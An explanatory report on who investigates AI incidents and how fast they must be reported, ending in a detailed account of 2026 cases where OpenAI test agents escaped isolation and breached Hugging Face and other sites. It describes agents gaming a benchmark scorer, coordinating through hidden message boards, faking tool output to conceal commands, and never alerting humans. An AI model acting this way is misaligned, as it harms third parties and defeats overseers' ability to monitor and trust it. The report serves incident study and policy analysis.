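# Who investigates incidents involving AI systems, and how fast they must be reported

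## What happens between an AI incident and an official investigation?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions leave out near misses. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long had systems for reporting incidents to an authority and investigating them. The rules for AI are recent, and several are still changing.

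An autonomous AI incident is one in which an AI system took harmful or unauthorised steps that no person had instructed it to take. Most systems capable of this are AI agents, models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. A failure in a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident with an agent runs through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. An investigator has to reconstruct that sequence.

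A hospital technician might find commands in the network logs that nobody on the staff ran. A misconfigured device or a bad software update may have produced them. A person may have broken in and had an AI model do much of the work. Or an AI agent may have gained access on its own while working on an unrelated task for a company the hospital has never dealt with. Attribution means determining whether the cause was an ordinary fault, a person using AI or an autonomous system, and the commands alone may not be enough to tell.

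BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 1,250 incidents that the US law firm handled in 2025, warns that attacks led by AI may look ordinary. Its example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. The AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with open-source tools, while human operators supervised and approved key decisions. The victims' logs might have looked much the same if nobody had approved anything. The two cases differ in who instructed the model. The agent's inputs and outputs could show this, but whoever runs the agent holds those records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends such activity logs partly because they can link an agent's behaviour to a user's choices.

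Which rules apply also depends on what the incident is attributed to. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) quote a statute that defines an incident partly as an occurrence that jeopardises systems "without lawful authority", and a botched update may not fit that description. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a plain malfunction of an AI system if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as a death. A faulty device with no AI in it falls outside the Act.

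### From the event to the finding

Someone first has to notice the incident. AI companies run automated filters on their models' inputs and outputs, run slower classifiers on the exchanges those filters flag, and periodically review the logs. People still catch many incidents that the automated systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. Among BakerHostetler's clients, the median time from occurrence to discovery was 3 days and the average was 29, so most intrusions were found quickly but a few stayed hidden much longer. Those were mostly attacks by people, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how long an AI agent would go unnoticed.

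The organisation must then decide whether the event is reportable, which is a separate step from noticing it. OpenAI had early signals weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, says an organisation has to work out whether the law covers it, whether the event is serious enough, and who has the authority to decide outside working hours. A reporting threshold that is vague or has loopholes also gives companies a reason to decide that they have nothing to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) recounts that where US states exempted encrypted data from breach notification, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the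 encryption key.

The report itself is the step that reporting laws govern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and finds no such duty at all in half of its sample. Where a duty exists, each law has its own addressee and its own name for what must go into the report:

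- CIRCIA, a US law of 2022, concerns the "covered cyber incident", a substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure organisation. CISA would receive the reports.
- The EU AI Act concerns the serious incident. Some reports go to national authorities and others to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.
- California's SB 53 concerns the "critical safety incident", a term for four kinds of event that a frontier developer must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

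An incident report does not automatically open an investigation. The office that receives it first has to decide how urgent it is and who should handle it. Some offices mainly forward reports to other agencies. According to Wei and Heim, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports and passes railway accidents to the railway regulator and ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency. There is no standard scale for ranking AI incidents, so two agencies could give the same report different priorities. A broader duty to report also makes sorting slower if officials have to read every report by hand.

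An investigation then reconstructs what happened and why. Forensic investigations for BakerHostetler's clients took a median of 23 days. The root cause remained unknown in 34% of the network intrusions.

The total delay is the sum of these stretches:

total delay = detection + judgement + reporting + triage + investigation

Suppose the hospital takes 3 days to notice the commands, 2 days to conclude that it has something to report and 3 days to file. The agency spends 2 days on triage and 23 on its investigation. The investigation opens 10 days after the event and the finding arrives after 33. A 72-hour limit on filing has governed 3 of those days. If lawmakers halved the limit to 36 hours, the finding would arrive after 31.5 days. (The 3 days for detection and the 23 for investigation match BakerHostetler's medians, and the other figures are invented. In real cases the stages overlap, and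 medians of separate stages do not add up to the median of the whole.)

A shorter deadline does nothing about an incident that nobody has detected, or one that the hospital has put down to a faulty update.

### What starts the clock

A reporting deadline depends on how much time the law allows and which event starts the clock. The starting event can matter as much as the number of hours. The clock may start when the incident occurs, when somebody discovers it, when the party that must report it becomes aware of it, or when that party reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. A developer can become aware of an incident long after the victim discovers it. Reasonable belief requires facts that point to a reportable incident, but not a finished investigation.

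Existing laws differ on this. US defence contractors have 72 hours from discovery, while companies listed on US stock exchanges have four business days from their own determination that an incident is material to investors, according to Mondaq's *The shifting nature of cyber incident regulatory reporting obligations*. Congress wrote 72 hours from reasonable belief into CIRCIA. The EU AI Act sets a general outer limit of 15 days from awareness for high-risk systems, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with the security of digital products, sets 24 hours from the manufacturer's awareness for an early warning and 72 hours for a notification, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) summarises them. (These are the periods in the legal texts; the dates from which they apply vary.)

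In the hospital example, the deadline under a 72-hour reporting period depends on which event triggers the period. The agent runs the commands at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 June. A technician notices them at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 June. By 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 June, the hospital's security team has ruled out a faulty update and has good grounds to believe there was an intrusion. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 June, the hospital reaches the company whose agent ran the commands, and the company first learns that something went wrong.

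| What starts the clock | When it happens | Report due | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Monday 1 June | Thursday 4 June | 3 |
| Discovery by the hospital | Thursday 4 June | Sunday 7 June | 6 |
| Reasonable belief at the hospital | Saturday 6 June | Tuesday 9 June | 8 |
| Awareness at the developer | Wednesday 10 June | Saturday 13 June | 12 |

If the deadline is counted from when the incident occurs, it expires in the same hour that the hospital first notices anything, so the hospital could not have met it. If it is counted from discovery, the hospital must both judge the incident and file its report before the deadline. Counting from reasonable belief is fairer to a victim that is still confused, but it sets no limit on how long the hospital can take to judge the incident. The longer the hospital believes a faulty update is to blame, the later its report is due.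 The US Department of Homeland Security encountered this problem with cyber incidents in general and, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, recommended that agencies write objective criteria for when the duty to report begins.

### Who holds the evidence

A hospital affected by an AI incident can see the damage and, if it keeps its own logs, which commands were run, which accounts ran them and which files changed. Many organisations leave logging to cloud providers and security firms, and a legal deadline does not pause while a vendor looks for the data. A quarter of the incidents that BakerHostetler handled in 2025 occurred at a vendor.

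The hospital cannot see the prompt that set the agent's task, the text in which the model reasoned about its next step, the full record of its actions, or the exact version of the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that investigators need these to identify an incident's causes, which can include flaws in how developers built the system, circumstances such as a web page containing malicious instructions, and the agent's own errors in handling the task. The reasoning text can help identify all three kinds of cause, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its actions.

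The developer, or another company that runs the agent, holds those records but may not know that its agent harmed anybody. Both problems arose at once in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the incident to an autonomous agent but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. It made the connection three days later, when stolen credentials in the two companies' files matched.

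Some laws, such as CIRCIA, require the victim to report an incident. Others require a report from the AI system's developer (SB 53) or provider (the EU AI Act). A hospital can report an intrusion without knowing who or what was behind it, but a developer may not realise it has outside harm to report until it connects its agent's records to an event on someone else's network. If both report, but to different agencies, an official still has to notice that the two reports describe the same event.

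The developer also keeps its records for only a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They also report that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A victim that took 29 days to notice an intrusion, the average BakerHostetler reports, would have one day left to find the right company and ask it to keep the data, unless that company had already flagged the session. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs, which must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short when a compromise builds up in small steps and nobody recognises it until late.

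### Reports for response and reports for learning

Some reports are meant to start a response. If an agency learns of the intrusion at the hospital in time, it can warn other hospitals, and a developer can shut the agent down. The agency therefore needs to know quickly who is affected, whether the activity is still going on and whom to call. Other reports are meant to help people avoid similar incidents. These have to explain the cause, which may take weeks to establish.

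US deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents depend largely on the purpose of the rule. Agencies concerned with national or economic security typically require a report within hours or days, while consumer protection and privacy rules allow between a week and two months after discovery, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023).

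One reporting duty can serve both purposes if it comes in phases. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice, so that officials can decide whether they need to act, followed by details once the company has investigated. Under the European Commission's draft template, companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the root cause in the final report. The OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, have proposed forms that collect detailed categories of cause from the outset. The Commission's approach is more realistic for a security team three days into an intrusion.

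People can also learn from incidents too minor to need an emergency response. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But Wei and Heim find few systems that serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their mistakes to an office that can fine them. The US aviation regulator addressed this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting system. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator copied the arrangement, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing, because they compete hard and share little about their models. Mandatory reporting generally covers only severe harm, so an agency that relies on it will hear of few near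 misses, however short the deadline.

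## How long did it take for the AI incidents of 2026 to be discovered and reported?

Several autonomous AI incidents of 2026 are now public, and two have enough known dates to measure the delay at each stage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and nine days passed before anyone established whose agents they were. OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government website in June, and the agency that runs it did not hear about it for twelve weeks. Most of the dates come from the developers, who decided what to publish.

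### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards in its public products, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them solve the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the attack the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

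Accounts of the incident start on different dates because they count from different events. OpenAI gives 8 July, when agents in the test gained access to the public internet. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that the earliest action Hugging Face recovered took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July. The longest account starts on 7 May, when OpenAI began a training run in which agents started leaving messages for one another. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, took that date from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. Counting from the entry into production systems on 11 July gives the shortest delays, and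 counting from 8 July adds three days to each.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after detecting the attack according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, so it detected the attack on about the day they got in. It published its disclosure on 16 July. By then it had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

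OpenAI made its enquiry as a worried customer on 17 July (16 July in Willison's timeline). On 19 July, eight days after the break-in and six days after Hugging Face had ended it, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On OpenAI's account, no alarm led it directly to the attack on Hugging Face. The company might have taken longer to find out about that attack if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that week. On 20 July the two companies found the matching credentials that revealed the connection.

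California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That roughly fits the exchange on 20 July, but it is hard to reconcile with the alert from OpenAI's own tool on 19 July.

The date of detection also depends on what counts as detection. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents misusing an internal software service during a test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and OpenAI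 resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier, though it has found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face's site in May was connected to the July attack. Staff had noticed agents breaking the rules 46 days before the break-in, so the delay over those weeks came less from failing to detect the behaviour than from not thinking it serious enough to stop the work.

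OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public on 21 July. The first announcement gave few details. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, were still asking how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI gave the main dates in its Black Hat talk on 5 August, including those of the earlier incidents in May, June and early July. It published its full 37-page technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement, and METR and Redwood published their own 91-page analysis the same day. Hugging Face had published its technical timeline sooner, on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

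The announcement also came before OpenAI had finished containing the models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told any US federal agency in those first days. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House's cyber office and OpenAI. When it published its article on 23 July, the FBI had declined to comment and the other two had not replied. Arnold and Llerena read state law as arguably not requiring OpenAI to report the incident.

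### The Australian government websites

On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. That month OpenAI's agents also got into sites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that one of the agents' tasks was to work out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the agents accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records.

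OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review of old logs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. If mid-August means the 15th, discovery took about 58 days and notification took another 26. OpenAI may have spent some of those 26 days working out whether the agents' actions called for a notice, since it can be unclear whether data on a government site was meant to be public. But it already had the agents' records and did not have to search for the site's owner.

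OpenAI e-mailed the notice to a public mailbox, so the 84 days end when it sent the message, and somebody responsible for security may have read it later. The last of the four agencies heard on 24 September, about 40 days after the discovery. OpenAI published an account of all four cases on 28 September, 102 days after the access to the Medicare portal.

### Cases with fewer dates

From May to July, OpenAI's agents used a small German wiki called DseWiki as a message board. Its moderators noticed the pages and were deleting them by 19 June, when one agent mentioned the deletions in a message, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The public found out in September, when Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported the findings of outside researchers. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut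 them down, because the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks or months and apparently chose not to disclose it.

OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", but it classifies the incident as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and distinguishes it from the attack on Hugging Face. This classification can affect what outsiders learn, because a company that files an event under research problems may never ask its lawyers or security team whether it needs to tell anyone. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents that promises to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

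On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites besides the wiki, and had found activity both before and after the period they first described. One of the researchers, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had used exposed credentials to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The site exists to publish such figures, so the harm was probably small.

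Much less is public about an episode in May involving packages on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Bonta's lawsuit refers to it, according to Inc. Russia.

Anthropic and Google had such cases too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest of these evaluations, depending on the day in April. Anthropic came forward only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May,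 which was confirmed in September, three to five months later.

### Which stage took longest

The table lists the cases and their publicly known dates. "Attribution" is the date somebody linked the event to the developer's AI system.

| Case | Event | Detection | Attribution | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | About 11 July by Hugging Face; 19 July by OpenAI | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July from Hugging Face; from OpenAI unknown | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face; both companies found the link |
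| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | Mid-August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim is a government agency | By 28 September | OpenAI, in its review |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May to July | By 19 June by moderators; by OpenAI unknown | By September | Unknown | Unknown | September | Moderators; outside researchers found the link |
| RubyGems packages (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 November | Unknown |
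| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Gemini) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |

Only the Hugging Face and Medicare cases have enough dates to separate the stages. In both, the longest stage was the one before the developer noticed anything. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, and its announcement came ten days after the break-in. In the Medicare case, the stage before the developer noticed took about 58 of the 84 days. Two cases from one company are weak evidence for a general claim, and the Hugging Face figure understates the delay because of the unexplained signals in May and June. Counting from 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue, the company took 23 days to understand what its agents were doing outside the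 company.

A rule requiring developers to give notice within 72 hours of learning of an incident would have changed little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI contacted it the day after the alert. Services Australia would have been notified about three weeks earlier, but the rule would not have shortened the 58 days before the developer became aware of the incident.

For the other cases, only the total time between event and disclosure is public. A gap of three months could mean that nobody noticed the incident for three months, or that the developer noticed in the first week and said nothing. The German wiki case may be closer to the second. Late detection calls for better monitoring, while withheld disclosure calls for a duty to report.

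Victims and outsiders discovered many of the incidents. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its own systems, and the wiki's moderators were deleting pages well before any researcher knew what the pages were. Reuters reports that AI firms have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

The record contains little information about governments. The only early notice with a date came from Hugging Face, which could not yet identify the source of the attack. Services Australia learned of its case as a website owner, a role that gives an agency no particular reason to warn others.

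### OpenAI's search through its old records

These are only the cases that came to light. OpenAI has been looking for more by going back month by month through about 50 petabytes of logs from its training and testing runs. According to Zahn, a broad search comes first, then three rounds of review by AI models narrow down the results, and human investigators look at each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. A smaller developer might not be able to pay for such a search.

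Discovery also depends on whether the logs still exist. OpenAI had kept the records of its research runs for months. If a customer ran an agent under an agreement to store nothing, there would be no records to review.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and says it also does so when in doubt. The cases range from the use of exposed credentials to "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts that agents left on other people's websites. Some recipients are governments and universities, partly because agents doing research tend to look for authoritative sources. OpenAI adds that a notice does not mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system, so many of the cases may be trivial.

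A month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. It expected to send more notices, some about events from months earlier, and had said the review would take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

The next figure came from the California lawsuit in November, in which Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number and the 100 notices measure different things, because one loss of control can affect several organisations or none. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his office's account, most of the intrusions that OpenAI notified organisations about had not been public before.

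No court has tested these allegations. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had notified the affected organisations and published a detailed report. He added that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. If he is right about the other labs, they may also have cases that outsiders don't know about. No other developer is known to have searched its records on this scale.

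The cases in the table are probably not typical. An attack that takes over a company's servers does noticeable damage, so people discover it within days, but a few unauthorised queries to a statistics portal can go unnoticed until someone has a reason to read the logs. The typical delay across all incidents is therefore likely to be longer than the one at Hugging Face, and it is still growing for incidents nobody has found. If an intrusion happened in May and OpenAI's reviewers find it in December, detection will have taken about seven months.

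## What can the developer and private investigators find out?

OpenAI did not need permission to search its old logs. Private investigators outside the company have no legal power to demand such records. They work with what a client or the developer gives them, or with traces an agent has left in public.

| Investigator | What it can see | Who lets it in | When it can start | Its interest in the result |
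|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, agent transcripts, account records, model versions | Nobody has to | As soon as it knows what to look for | It may be liable, and its own staff's decisions are at issue |
| Incident-response firm hired by the victim | Logs and machines on the victim's network | The victim | Within hours or days of the call | The victim pays it |
| Incident-response firm hired by the developer | Whatever the developer opens to it | The developer | Within hours or days of the call | The developer pays it |
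| Independent evaluator | Transcripts and staff that the developer makes available | The developer | Once both sides agree on terms | It needs access to developers in future |
| Outside researcher | Public traces, such as posts on a website | Nobody has to | When somebody finds the traces | Credit for the discovery |

### The developer's own records

Whoever holds the prompts can usually tell whether a person told the model to attack. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September 2025 and took ten days to work out the extent of the espionage campaign that it disclosed in November. During those ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. Its investigators could see what the operators had typed, including their false claim to work for security firms doing authorised tests. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored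 group, which it calls GTG-1002, was behind the campaign. Prompts and account records are good evidence that people were directing the model but weaker evidence of who employed them, and outsiders can do little to check the attribution without those records.

In the Hugging Face case, the records of the developer, OpenAI, showed how the behaviour had evolved. The agents communicated through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI traced the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs.

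A developer can also hold the evidence for weeks before anyone reads it. In an August letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) quoted an account from four people familiar with the company's training practices, who said that OpenAI often ran several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data these produced.

When a developer investigates itself, it decides how to describe the result. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The attorneys general stressed that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems, but they give different impressions of the company. OpenAI's technical report in August disclosed more, including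 the alarms of June and July, but left the company's handling of them to a separate internal review.

A more serious accusation concerns the German wiki. Reuters, citing four unnamed people, reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson answered, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison, who quotes both passages, calls the denial quite narrow. It refers to "the incident", while the sources described resistance to widening the inquiry. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, OpenAI also said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

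Four anonymous sources and a spokesperson's denial are not enough to decide who is right. Companies do have an incentive to limit their searches, since a wider search means more victims to notify and more evidence for plaintiffs. But OpenAI later paid for an expensive search of its old logs, which is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of not looking.

### Incident-response firms

An incident-response firm investigates a break-in for a client, usually the victim. It copies logs and disks, works out which accounts and machines the intruder used, and removes any access the intruder still has. The client mostly wants its services back, and may not want to pay for weeks of further work to identify the intruder.

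Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, whom its disclosure does not name. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a US security company, to check its own understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks and to third parties. CrowdStrike's experts were assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often choose because US law may then protect the findings from disclosure in a lawsuit. The client also largely decides which of such a firm's findings are made public.

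The victim's network holds good evidence of what an intruder did. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It used AI models to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download), and ran it on its own machines.

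The log also showed that software was driving the attack, because no human team could have typed thousands of commands over a weekend from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. But the commands on the victim's network would look the same whether or not a person had started the software and left it running. Hugging Face considered whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, but in fact a developer was testing its own models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case on 20 July as a shift towards "AI-led operations" in hacking. That was a fair reading of the disclosure, which contained nothing to suggest that the agents were taking a test.

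Investigators normally trace an attack by finding out who owns the accounts and network addresses it used. In this case, many of them belonged to bystanders. The agents logged in with credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They relayed commands through an application that somebody else was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and passed data through public screenshot and paste services.

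OpenAI found the credentials that linked the two companies' cases in an outside storage account that its agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If someone had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no developer would have had records to compare.

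### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also gave access to independent evaluators, who study AI models they did not build. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their inquiry. The three investigators agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, and began that evening. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, and was contracting with METR for the investigation.

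The three had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, ending on 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators first had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 285, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant agent activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Combined with the earlier set, the total was about 1,300, all including the models' reasoning. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments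 of files.

To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, and a likely author in six more. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released to the public.

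The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw offers no way in. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the strings without breaking in. Their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject strings obtained this way. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed with the strings they already had.

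The agents' reasoning changed the accepted explanation. OpenAI had announced in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face also inferred, in the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agent expected to find the test's reference solutions there and was trying to cheat. Both companies were right about the cheating, but only the agents' reasoning showed that most of them were after the scoring method rather than the answers.

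The prompts are also evidence about who was responsible. Each included an instruction to use only the specified flaw, which is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on another company. But once the agents were on the board, they took assignments from one another, and one agent sent out hundreds. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could not pursue this because questions about training were outside their remit.

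Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had tampered with the evidence by making a tool appear to run one command while it ran another. The investigators learned of this only on their third visit. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they cannot rule out subtler ones.

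The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, because the transcripts they read show only failed attempts to do so. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, when altering the board would have been easier. Intruders ordinarily can't reach the developer's records, but these agents were running on the developer's own systems.

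There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that the analysis agents lied to them, but say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

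The investigators could not rerun the main model to see whether it would repeat the behaviour, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs includes access to every model involved and the ability to search the training data for similar episodes. The three investigators had neither, but they did have the interviews and most of the transcripts that METR also asks for.

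### What the developer kept out of scope

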